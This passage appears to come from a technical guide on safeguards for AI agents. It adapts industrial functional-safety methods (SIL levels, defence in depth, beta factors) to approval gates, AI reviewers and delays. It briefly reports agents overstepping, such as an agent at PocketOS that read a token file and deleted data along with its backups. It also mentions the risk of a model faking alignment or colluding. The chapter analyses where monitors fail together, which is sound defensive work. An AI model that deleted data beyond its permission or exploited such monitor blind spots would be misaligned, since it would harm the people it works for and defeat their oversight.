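A cap limits how much an agent can do before somebody has to approve more. The gate keeps a running total, adds each requested action to it, and holds any request that would push the total over the cap.

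A limit on each action does not cap the total loss. If an agent may refund up to €50 without approval, a thousand refunds could cost €50,000. The worst loss is the largest permitted amount, times the number of actions per hour, times the hours until somebody intervenes. At 20 refunds an hour, a fault that runs for a 14-hour night could cost €14,000. A daily limit of €500 would reduce that to €500, or €1,000 if the limit resets during the night. Fokou's system checks actions one by one and leaves it to limits of this kind to stop large numbers of individually acceptable actions.

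The spending total has to cover every agent and credential that can spend the money, since ten agents with €500 each can lose €5,000. It also has to be stored outside any checkpoint, or restoring an agent would reset the total and let the agent spend its allowance again. The gate should reserve the amount before the payment starts, because otherwise two agents could both see the last €50 as available and both spend it.

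Many small actions can also use up a cap. A faulty agent might spend the day's allowance on pointless refunds by ten in the morning, and a customer with a genuine claim would then have to wait for a person. Caps on deletion also don't protect individual rows, so an agent limited to deleting 100 rows a day can still delete an important one.

### Commit points in the database example

The company can apply several of these techniques to its customer-table job. This version uses the safer order, with the email before the deletion.

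| Step | Commit point without precautions | Precaution | New commit point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the schema, rehearse on a copy | None | None needed | None |
| Build the new table | None, since the company can drop it | None needed | None |
| Switch the application to it | The first change by a customer | Copy each new change back to the old table | When the copying stops |
| Email the customers | When each message leaves the mail service | Hold the messages for 30 minutes, then send 400 and wait a day | After 30 minutes for the first 400, and a day later for the other 39,600 |
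| Delete the old table | When the command runs | Take a snapshot, test it, and hide the table for five weeks | The end of the five weeks |

The email and the final deletion are irreversible in themselves, so Stonebraker and colleagues' rule puts them in separate jobs. The first job builds the table, switches the application and ends with the email. If the switch fails, the job's compensations point the application back at the old table and then drop the new one. The second job hides the old table, waits, and ends with the deletion.

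The copying stops when the company hides the old table, so the switch becomes harder to undo five weeks before the deletion. During those weeks, the company can still bring the old table back, but it would have to re-enter any changes customers had made since the copying stopped. After the deletion, the old data survives only in the snapshot.

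## Setting how reliable each gate must be

In the customer-table example, a mistaken command now has to get past an approval gate, a delay and a tested snapshot before it permanently destroys anything. Each of these can fail, and the company still doesn't know whether they are reliable enough together. Engineers who design emergency shutdowns for chemical plants have the same problem. Many rely on IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. They start with how often people would accept the accident happening, then work out how often the safety system may fail.

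### From an accident rate to a requirement

Suppose the pressure in a tank reaches a dangerous level once every five years, and a valve has to open each time. Engineers call each of these events a demand. If the valve fails on one demand in 50, the tank will burst about once in 250 years:

accident rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

A company that accepts only one burst in 1,000 years therefore needs a valve that fails on no more than one demand in 200.

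IEC 61508 sorts such requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs), and SIL 4 is the strictest. It has separate scales for rare and frequent demands:

| Level | Up to one demand a year: probability of failure on demand | Factor by which this reduces the risk | More than one demand a year, or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
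| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

(10⁻² is one in 100, and 10⁻⁶ is one in a million.)

There are two scales because a valve can stick without anyone noticing. If demands are rare, a routine test will probably find the fault before the valve is needed, so engineers care about the chance that the valve is stuck when the pressure rises. If demands are constant, any dangerous failure can lead straight to an accident, so they care about how often the valve fails.

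Railway signalling is in the second group. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that signals and points protect trains all the time, as part of normal operation. European rail engineers set a "tolerable hazard rate" for each signalling function and use the hourly bands. An interlocking usually has to meet SIL 4, which allows less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years. The limit applies to each function separately, so a network with 1,000 functions at the limit would have a dangerous failure about every 11 years.

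Most plants have several safeguards against the same accident. In layer of protection analysis, engineers list them all and multiply:

accident rate = demand rate × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Each *p* is the probability that one layer fails when it is needed to prevent the accident. Multiplying these probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently of each other and of whatever caused the demand. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which reproduces the IEC's explanation, sets the same condition for the single-layer formula.

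### An agent with 29 dangerous actions a year

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day, and its managers will accept one accident in ten years. An accident here means an irreversible action that nobody wanted and nobody stopped. Some of the inputs come from measurements, and others are guesses:

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 10,000 a day | Invented |
| Share that are irreversible | 0.8% | Anthropic's sample of API calls |
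| Irreversible calls that are wrong | 1 in 1,000 | A guess |
| Wrong calls that the gate misses | 11% | Anthropic's test of auto mode with planted commands |
| Missed calls that somebody cancels during a delay | 95% | A guess |

The agents make 80 irreversible calls a day, of which 0.08 are wrong on average, so the safeguards face about 29 dangerous demands a year. To keep accidents to one every ten years, the safeguards together may miss at most 0.1 ÷ 29.2 = 0.0034 of those demands, or about one in 290.

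| Safeguards | Accidents a year |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| People who miss 86.4%, like the testers in Anthropic's study | 25 |
| An AI reviewer that misses 11% | 3.2 |
| The same AI reviewer, then a delay that catches 95% of the rest | 0.16 |
| Target | 0.1 |

The AI reviewer and the delay together still allow an accident about every six years. The company could reach its target with a delay that catches 97%, a gate that misses less than 7%, or 40% fewer irreversible calls, for example by removing the email tool from agents that rarely need it. Safety engineers would try reducing the calls first. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, good practice under IEC 61508 is to make the design itself safer before adding protective devices.

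The result depends heavily on the guess that one irreversible call in 1,000 is wrong. If the true figure is one in 100, the company will have 1.6 accidents a year even with both safeguards. If it is one in 10,000, the company will have about one accident every 60 years.

The calculation also assumes that an agent asks once and gives up if refused. If an agent tries the same dangerous action three times, and the gate has an independent 11% chance of missing each attempt, the chance that at least one gets through is about 30%. Limiting retries therefore matters almost as much as lowering the miss rate.

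### Where the method stops fitting

An 11% miss rate is just outside the SIL 1 band, which ends at 10%. With 116 misses in 1,053 tests, the true rate for such commands could be from 9.3% to 13.1%, so the gate might qualify on miss rate alone. But a plant engineer would probably not give it a SIL at all. IEC 61511 is the version of the standard for chemical plants and similar industries, and Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) contains the text of its first edition. It allows an ordinary control system, not designed to the safety standards, to count as a layer of protection only if the company claims that it reduces risk by a factor of less than ten. A gate that misses 11% reduces risk by a factor of nine, which is useful and about as much as the rules would allow for ordinary equipment.

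The demand rate causes a bigger problem because a gate with 29 demands a year belongs on the hourly scale, where the same target gets a different SIL rating. One accident in ten years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is slightly too high even for SIL 1. On the rare-demand scale, the equivalent total miss rate of 0.0034 would be SIL 2.

The level of reliability a safeguard needs can depend on how failures are measured. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a drum that collects waste gas before it is burned. An automatic valve must open if the pressure gets too high, and a mechanical device backs it up. The target allows both to fail together once in 10,000 years. At two demands a year, the valve may fail on one demand in 200, which is SIL 2. At 20 demands a year, it may fail on only one in 2,000,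 which is SIL 3. But if reliability is measured in failures per hour, the same target requires only SIL 1, regardless of the number of demands. IEC 61511 permits either measure for frequent demands and gives no guidance on choosing between them. According to the chip maker Analog Devices, the two measures agree at about one demand every 10,000 hours, or slightly less than one a year.

A SIL alone is therefore ambiguous for an agent. A company can avoid this by stating its target in accidents per year, along with the demand rate it assumed.

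### Faults that repeat

The tables work best for random hardware failures. Nobody can predict when a particular part will wear out, but the failure rate across many similar parts is fairly steady. If a valve fails λ times per hour and somebody tests it every τ hours, the average chance that it is already broken when needed is about λτ/2. In the waste-gas example, the valve and its electronics together fail about four times in a million hours. Testing them every 2,439 hours, or between three and four times a year, brings that chance to one in 200. Testing twice as often would halve it.

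A classifier's errors resemble what engineers call systematic failures, which have a definite cause and recur until somebody changes the design. A classifier that treats "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch today will probably do the same tomorrow. It doesn't wear out, so testing it twice as often doesn't change its miss rate. According to a note in IEC 61511, systematic failures can't be quantified statistically because the events that lead to them are hard to predict.

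A classifier's errors are partly random. Claude Code's classifier gave different answers when Yang and colleagues reran it on the same actions. But enough of the errors are systematic to make an average miss rate misleading. Suppose a gate misses 2% of plainly destructive commands and 74% of commands that depend on what the user agreed to. If one dangerous action in eight is of the second kind, the overall miss rate is 11%. If a new group of users gives vaguer instructions and that share rises to half, the miss rate becomes 38% without any change to the gate, and the company can expect 11 accidents a year before accounting for the delay.

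Doing the calculation separately for each kind of action is therefore safer. Emails, payments and deletions have different demand rates, and the same gate may miss very different shares of each. They also need different targets, since a company might accept a wrongly sent newsletter every year but a leak of customer records only once in a century.

A good test score wouldn't be enough to earn a SIL, because the standards also require a controlled development process, with written safety requirements, independent checks at each step and a formal procedure for later changes. Much of this exists to catch systematic faults that testing misses, as an independent wire count would have done before the accident at Clapham Junction. The standards also set rules for the equipment's structure. IEC 61511, for example, requires a SIL 2 function that faces frequent demands to keep working after any single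 hardware fault.

A company that buys an AI reviewer from a vendor can't supply most of this evidence. It usually has no access to the training data and can't trace a particular decision back to a written requirement. Even the vendor would find such tracing hard because, as ISO/IEC notes, machine learning developers rely less on a specification and more on data.

### How much evidence a claim needs

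Suppose the company tests its gate on *n* dangerous actions and the gate catches all of them. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of such a perfect score is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time is about

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a safeguard misses none of n test cases, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20.) A perfect score on 30 cases therefore shows only that the miss rate is probably below 10%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 300 cases without a miss, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000. The example's total of 0.0034 would need about 880 cases, or about 1,390 if the safeguards missed one of them.

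At 29 dangerous actions a year, the company would have to wait 30 years for 880 to occur naturally, so it has to write its own test cases, as Anthropic did when it planted commands in its study.

When a test does find misses, a common way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval. For an observed miss rate *r* in *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

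Anthropic's March test had nine misses in 52 cases, for which the formula gives a miss rate between 9.4% and 29.7%. In the example, that means 2.7 to 8.7 accidents a year before the delay, which is too wide a range to plan around.

These limits are correct only if the test cases are independent and resemble the ones the gate will face. A thousand calls from one session may contain a single mistake repeated many times. Bensalem and colleagues list estimating reliability from such linked records as an open problem in agent safety.

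*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how badly an unrepresentative test can mislead. Its gates check whether an agent has finished a job, rather than whether an action is safe, but the statistics are the same. The researchers damaged finished work in various ways and counted how often the gates accepted it. They found 47 faulty gates in their own catalogue, all of which had passed review. One was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for the kinds of citation on its list of genuine ones, so it never checked an invented case from an unfamiliar series of law reports.

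After repairs, the gates rejected all 209 damaged pieces of work, and the researchers calculated a miss rate of at most 1.8%. When they damaged the work in new ways without changing the gates, the gates accepted 23.3% of the damaged pieces. The repairs had fixed the faults that the first set of tests could reveal, so the perfect score mainly showed that those faults were gone.

A company should therefore withhold some kinds of test case from the people who tune the gate, and replace those cases once they have led to a repair.

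### When to loosen a gate

A month without an accident is weak evidence that an approval step is unnecessary. Even at 3.2 accidents a year, about three months in four would pass without one. This matters because somebody will suggest dropping the step after a few such months.

Measuring how often the agent is wrong is quicker. The agents in the example make 80 irreversible calls a day, so reviewers could examine 3,000 of them in under six weeks. If all 3,000 are correct, the error rate is probably below one in 1,000. This measurement would replace the weakest guess in the calculation. The review would have to be much more careful than routine approval, because reviewers who miss most errors could also report that all the calls were correct.

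A good record justifies loosening the gate only for the kind of action it covers. IEC 61511 lets a company support a SIL 4 claim with failure data and extensive operating experience of the components, but that experience should come from a similar environment and a system of comparable complexity. By the same reasoning, 3,000 correct appointment reminders are a good reason to let an agent send reminders without approval, perhaps with a daily cap, but not to let it send refund offers.

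Tightening a gate requires much less evidence than loosening it. One dangerous action that gets through is enough to reveal a weakness, even if it hardly changes the estimated miss rate. The operator can then add a fixed rule that must also approve future actions of that kind. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that when a model and a fixed check must both approve, together they never accept more bad work than the fixed check alone, although they may reject more good work.

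Updates can make the old evidence worthless, because the agent and the reviewer are both models. A new agent may make fewer mistakes but different ones, and a new reviewer may miss cases that the old one caught. Even a more capable reviewer can miss more, as Codex's did in Yang and colleagues' tests. ISO/IEC warn that the behaviour of systems that keep learning can gradually move away from what engineers tested. When a provider replaces a model, the same change can happen overnight. A new tool or a new group of users can have a similar effect, since either changes the actions that reach the gate.

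If the provider allows it, the company can stay on one version of the model until it has tested the next. Otherwise, it can return to the stricter gate after every update and loosen the gate again once the new version has passed the old tests and some new ones.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

There is no finished standard for certifying an AI reviewer. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, notes that mature functional safety standards don't cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. The report offers guidance but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. An AI reviewer that can block actions belongs to the first category, and a fixed rule that stops an agent's deletion belongs to the second.

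Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) explain how the report classifies AI in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*. Its usage levels run from A1, where AI makes automatic decisions within a safety system, to D, where AI has no effect on the safety function. It also has three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review class I with existing safety methods, class II only partly, and class III not at all. A language model that approves or blocks actions by itself would probably be A1 and class III, which is about the hardest combination to justify.

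Flehmig and colleagues designed their own system to fit level D. It predicts how hydrogen leaked during ship refuelling will spread, so operators can act early. A separate shutdown system with a conventional controller stops the refuelling when the gas reaches a flammable concentration, whatever the AI predicts.

A company could likewise leave its AI reviewer out of the safety calculation. Fixed limits would then have to meet the whole target, and anything the reviewer caught would be extra protection. This would be demanding, because in the example the delay alone would have to catch 99.7% of the wrong calls instead of 97%.

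A successor, TS 22440, is being developed. BSI, the British standards body, says it is needed because existing general standards don't fully cover AI in safety-critical systems. The first part will contain requirements for companies to use alongside those standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. The comment period for ISO/IEC's third part, a set of examples also titled *Artificial intelligence*, closed in April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as a committee draft.

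Researchers have proposed some of what is missing. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that measures such as an agent's rate of unsafe actions could serve as evidence in a functional safety analysis, but doesn't offer them as a safety standard. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) calls for graded certification of agents, like the schemes for aircraft and cars.

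Even once finished, TS 22440 may not apply to much of what software agents do. TR 5469 defines harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment, which clearly covers a burst tank but may not cover a deleted customer table.

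## Whether several layers fail independently

The estimate of one accident every six years comes from multiplying the AI reviewer's miss rate by the share of mistakes that a delay fails to catch. As in layer of protection analysis, this is valid only if the reviewer and the delay fail independently. But the commands the reviewer misses may be mostly ones that look harmless, so people may also be slow to notice the damage they cause. If the delay catches only 80% of those commands instead of 95%, the company has 0.64 accidents a year, four times as many.

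### Five levels of defence in a nuclear plant

Nuclear engineers deal with this problem through defence in depth, successive layers of protection arranged so that one failure alone does not cause harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published the standard account, *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (INSAG-10), in 1996. In a typical water-cooled reactor, four physical barriers hold in the radioactive material: the fuel itself, its cladding, the sealed cooling circuit and the containment building. Five levels of equipment and procedures protect those barriers and the public, and each takes over when the one before it fails. The last column of the table gives rough equivalents for the agent that replaces a company's customer table.

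| Level | In a nuclear plant | In the customer-table job |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prevent abnormal operation | Cautious design, good construction, trained staff | A login with only the powers the job needs, and a rehearsal on a copy |
| 2. Detect and control abnormal operation | Automatic controls that bring the plant back to normal | A gate that refuses a wrong command and tells the agent why |
| 3. Control the accidents that designers planned for | Safety systems that protect the reactor core | A deletion that only hides the table for five weeks |
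| 4. Limit a severe accident | Staff improvise with whatever still works, such as any source of fresh water | An administrator restores the snapshot |
| 5. Limit the harm outside | Sheltering, evacuation and control of food | Staff warn customers and help them correct their records |

Early plants had only the first three levels. Engineers added the other two after studying severe accidents, such as the core melt at Three Mile Island in 1979. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses all five.

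INSAG-10 calls the independence of the levels "a key element", because a fire, flood or earthquake can both cause an accident and disable the equipment for dealing with it. Distance and strong walls protect against such events, but protecting against a mistake in design or maintenance requires different kinds of equipment. If two identical pumps are in separate rooms, a fire in one room will leave the other pump working, but a manufacturing fault they share can disable both. In later guidance on small reactors, the IAEA wrote that experience had shown the need to consider fully whether the levels are independent enough.

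Independence also makes a safety claim easier to test. Suppose a company wants two gates that together miss no more than one dangerous action in 400. If the gates are independent, each may miss up to one in 20, and about 60 test cases per gate without a miss are enough to support that. If the company can't assume independence, it has to test the pair together, which takes about 1,200 cases. The IAEA likewise says that when a reactor's levels of defence depend on each other, each has to be more reliable, and that engineers have too few past failures to show that it is.

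A plant is not allowed to keep running without one level of protection just because the others still work. By the same rule, an agent should not delete anything while the snapshot service is down, even if the approval gate still works.

### Swiss cheese and the beta factor

The psychologist James Reason compared layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in each slice are the conditions under which that layer fails, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the risk depends on whether the layers fail under the same conditions. Ten layers that each fail one time in ten will all fail together once in ten billion times if they are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail under the same conditions, in which case nine of the layers add no protection.

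A common-cause failure occurs when one cause defeats several layers at once. At PocketOS, deleting one volume removed both the database and the backups stored with it.

Engineers often allow for such causes with a beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures that also disable its twin. If each of two identical components fails with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is about

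β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The first term covers failures from shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With *p* at 1% and β at 5%, the result is 0.059%, about six times the 0.01% that independence would give. A third identical component lowers it only to 0.050%, because the shared cause disables that one too. Once shared causes account for most of the risk, a company gains more by removing one of those causes than by adding another copy of the same safeguard.

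Engineers usually assume a β between 1% and 10% for hardware. Nobody has established comparable values for AI reviewers, but some published counts give an idea of how much two reviewers overlap.

### Joint misses in the tester study

When Anthropic showed 1,053 dangerous commands to paid testers and to its auto mode classifier, it also reported how often one caught a command that the other let through. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

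| | Testers caught it | Testers missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier caught it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier missed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 11.0% of the commands and the testers missed 86.4%. If they failed independently, about 100 commands (9.5%) would have gotten past both, but 110 (10.4%) did.

That small difference is close to the largest possible, because the two could not jointly miss more than the 116 commands that the classifier missed. The overlap is clearer in the testers' catch rate, which was 14.6% for commands the classifier caught but only 5.2% for those it missed. If the testers' catches had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, but they caught six. If each command counts as a separate test, chance alone would produce such a shortfall in fewer than one study in 100.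 Some of the commands were probably harder for both the testers and the classifier to recognise as dangerous.

In the example with 29 dangerous actions a year, putting reviewers like these behind the classifier would reduce accidents from 3.2 a year to 3.05, before any delay.

These counts are weak evidence about careful reviewers who know the project. A developer who knows which branches a colleague still needs, as the classifier does not, might catch many of its misses, or might find the same commands hard to judge. A company can find out by collecting the commands its classifier missed in tests, mixing them into its reviewers' normal requests in a form that does no harm if approved, and measuring what share the reviewers refuse. The calculation should use that share rather than the reviewers' overall catch rate.

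### Why separate reviewers make the same mistakes

Two reviewers can fail together even if they never communicate, because some cases are harder than others. Take the invented gate from the reliability calculation, which misses 2% of plainly destructive commands and 74% of those that depend on what the user agreed to. One dangerous command in eight is of the second kind, so the gate misses 11% overall. Now add a second gate with the same strengths and weaknesses that decides every case separately. Independence would predict that both miss 1.2%. The correct figure is

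7/8 × 0.02² + 1/8 × 0.74² = 6.9%

Almost all of this comes from the second kind of command. When one gate misses a command, the other misses it too 63% of the time, far higher than a typical β for hardware.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general formula, which comes from earlier work by Eckhardt and Lee on software faults. If *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*) are the chances that two reviewers miss a case *x*, then

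P(both miss) = average of *a* × average of *b* + covariance of *a* and *b*

The covariance is positive when both reviewers find the same cases hard. It can be negative when each is good at the cases the other finds hard, and the pair then does better than two independent reviewers would.

Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each answer. In 1986, in the best-known experiment on this question, John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked 27 programmers at two universities to write a program from one specification, without talking to each other. The program was a simplified missile-defence system that decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures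 were independent.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They generated 69 programs using combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 passed an initial screen of 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if they failed independently.

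Most of the faulty programs had the same geometric error. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a straight line, the circle through them is enormous, but a much smaller one would contain them. The error appeared in programs written with different tools and in different languages, and many pairs failed on the same inputs.

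Majority voting still reduced failures, from 387 for the average program to 131 for the average group of three. But more than half of the single-program average comes from one program that failed 10,469 times, and any two programs that answer correctly can outvote it. Voting can't remove an error that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups failed 419 times.

Ron and colleagues trace much of the overlap to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Vague requests cause a similar problem at an approval gate. If the user never stated a limit, a second reviewer reading the same request won't know about it either.

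AI models can also make the same mistakes because they learn from much of the same public text and code. Among the studies Ghanem collects, Nogueira and colleagues tested programs from 12 models on 224 problems. Combining five programs by vote gave less than half the improvement possible if their errors had been independent, and the choice of models mattered more than the choice of programming language. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models similar to itself. Using a reviewer from a different company therefore helps less than it seems to, since both companies may have trained their models on the same material.

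Ghanem suggests measuring the overlap directly. If an AI reviewer misses 30% of the flaws in code that an agent wrote, but only 15% of flaws that somebody planted independently, the ratio is 2. Any ratio above 1 means that the reviewer shares some of the agent's blind spots. Studies so far have compared programs with other programs, or models with the models that judge them. Ghanem hypothesizes that models also fail together when they write, defend and attack the same software, but notes that this is untested.

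Training methods can also share weaknesses. Dung and Mai checked seven ways of making AI models safe against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the methods fit easily into current practice: training on people's ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker model's answers. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, including a model learning early on to pretend it shares its developers' goals. The analysis suggests combining methods with different weaknesses, such as having two models debate in front of a judge and adjusting a model's internal representations.

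The comparison is based on argument rather than measurement, and its summary table doesn't always match its text. For one method, the text mentions risks of deception and collusion that the table doesn't list as weaknesses. But the concern applies directly to an approval gate, because if developers trained the agent and its reviewer in the same way, whatever went wrong with one may have gone wrong with the other. A rule that compares an email's recipient with an approved list isn't trained, so it wouldn't share a flaw that came from training.

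### When another layer makes people and agents check less

Multiplying failure rates also assumes that each layer works as well alongside other layers as it does alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that this assumption can be wrong for agents. They asked either one agent or a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which target to miss.

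With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the teams' software caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and five or less for the other two. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points, and the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. How a model behaves alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

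On the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to try to fix it if they did notice. In a statistical analysis, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap, although they explained much less on the news task. Each agent tended to stay within its own part of the job, which is usually what its developers want.

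Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one agent was responsible for meeting them and had permission to change any file.

All the models were Anthropic's, and the agents were writing software, not approving commands, so the result applies to gates only by analogy. The analogy is plausible for people as well. Parasuraman and Manzey, whom Ghanem cites, found that even experts check less carefully when an automated system is usually right. A company that puts a person behind an AI reviewer should therefore measure that person's catch rate with the AI reviewer in place.

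### The proposal for three layers

Bensalem and colleagues object that most systems check an agent's intentions but not its surroundings. They propose three layers that check different things at different times. In their example, a caregiver asks a care-home robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock and to bring water if anyone needs it.

The intent layer checks the plan before the robot looks at its surroundings, and would reject one that disturbs residents during rest hours. The environment layer then uses the sensors to block the visit to room 15, where a medical procedure is under way, and to set a speed limit for a dim corridor. The execution layer runs while the robot moves, and stops it if a resident steps in front of it.

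Let *U*, *O* and *F* mean that intent, environment and execution are each safe. The chance that the whole run is safe is

P(safe) = P(*U*) × P(*O*, given *U*) × P(*F*, given *U* and *O*)

This formula does not assume independence, because each later factor counts only the runs that were safe so far. With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, the result is 0.857. Those conditional values are hard to measure. If a company knows only how often each layer fails overall, it can still use a cautious bound:

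P(safe) ≥ 1 − (sum of the three failure probabilities)

With failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8%, at least 77% of runs are safe, however the failures overlap.

Bensalem and colleagues offer another lower bound, which adds the chance of each pair of layers failing together, but it is actually an upper bound because it doesn't subtract the chance that all three fail. With their own inputs, it gives 0.830, while the exact value is 0.826. Anyone who used it to certify a system would overstate the system's safety.

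These layers also don't back each other up. A perfect check of the caregiver's intentions does nothing about a resident in the corridor, so all three have to work. That reverses the effect of failing together, as a case with two layers that each fail 10% of the time shows:

| | Failures are independent | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Either layer can prevent the accident | 1% of runs are unsafe | 10% |
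| Both layers have to work | 19% of runs are unsafe | 10% |

Before counting layers, an operator needs to know which row applies, because three checks on three different hazards may leave each hazard with only one safeguard.

Bensalem and colleagues also claim to prove that three layers are the minimum. They argue that each kind of safety depends on information that becomes available at a different time. A design with fewer stages must therefore either decide something too early or contain the three stages inside one component. The second alternative makes the claim hard to refute, because any single program that checks three things in order counts as three layers. The proof supports checking at three times, but not building three separate components. (Separate components do have a practical advantage, since outsiders can test each one.)

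The proof also requires the check of intent to finish before the system observes the world, although safety requires only that it finish before the system acts. A gate can combine the first two stages by looking up who owns a job and then deciding whether the user's request covers it, which often gives a better decision. One reason to keep the stages separate is that observing can itself be risky, as when the agent at PocketOS opened the file containing the token.

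Many software actions have no third stage either. A command that drops a table either runs or doesn't, so two stages would be enough. A batch of 40,000 emails does need supervision while it runs, as does a robot's movement, which takes time and can go wrong on the way. The useful part of the proposal is its timing rule, which is to check each condition when the facts are available and there is still time to act on them.

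### Making the layers different

The most direct way to reduce overlap between reviewers' mistakes is to give them different information. Two models that read the same transcript can both accept the same misleading description of a command. If one sees the user's request and the other sees what the command did in a rehearsal, they are less likely to both miss the error. A person can add knowledge that no log contains, but people who see the AI's verdict first may adopt it. Ghanem recommends having people form their own judgement before they see the AI's, and Buçinca and colleagues found in experiments that this reduces over-reliance.

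Layers can also work by different mechanisms. A fixed spending limit, a delay and a snapshot don't interpret language, so clever wording in a request has no effect on them. Bensalem and colleagues suggest basing the robot's last layer on a model of its physical movement that shares nothing with the language model. But such mechanisms cover only some problems. A spending limit doesn't prevent a file from being leaked, and no fixed rule can check whether it is the rule the company needs.

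Finally, different people and accounts should hold the authority to act, to approve and to erase the backup. Otherwise one stolen password, or one manager in a hurry, can defeat every layer. The person who can stop the agent also needs a way to stop it that doesn't go through the agent. Yue had no such way when her agent was clearing out her inbox.

Listing what could go wrong, and following each cause through all the layers, shows which of them overlap. For deleting the old customer table, the list might begin like this:

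| What goes wrong | Approval | Five-week delay | Snapshot, kept for 30 days after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer doesn't know that accounts uses the table every month | Fails | Works, because the report breaks while the table is only hidden | Works |
| The agent finds an administrator's password | Fails | Fails, because the agent can erase the table at once | Fails if the password also covers the snapshot |
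| Nobody notices for three months that the new table has wrong data | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Keeping the snapshot in a separate account would solve the problem in the second row. The problem in the third row is harder because the delay and the snapshot both depend on somebody noticing the error in time, even though they seem to be different mechanisms. Keeping the snapshot for a year would help, and so would comparing a random sample of records in the two tables before the deletion.

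## Agents that operate laboratories, plants and other physical equipment

Restoring a snapshot cannot repair a burst tank, so industrial plants depend on stopping equipment before it does damage. They usually have separate control and safety systems. The control system runs the process from minute to minute. The safety system monitors a few critical measurements and shuts equipment down if one of them leaves its safe range. An agent can propose or change settings in the control system, as long as it has no way to write to the safety system.

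### One trip, from sensor to valve

Suppose a pipeline is filling a petrol tank. A gauge sends the level to the control room, and an operator stops the flow when the tank is nearly full. A second sensor, a switch with its own wiring, is mounted higher up. If petrol reaches it, the switch cuts the power to a valve on the inlet pipe, and a spring closes the valve. Engineers call this automatic shutdown a trip. A cut wire also closes the valve, much as a broken track circuit turns a railway signal red.

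An agent could choose the tank and the flow rate in place of the operator. If it sent petrol to a full tank, the trip would still close the valve, because the switch takes no commands from the control system. A careless agent would set off the trip more often but couldn't disable it.

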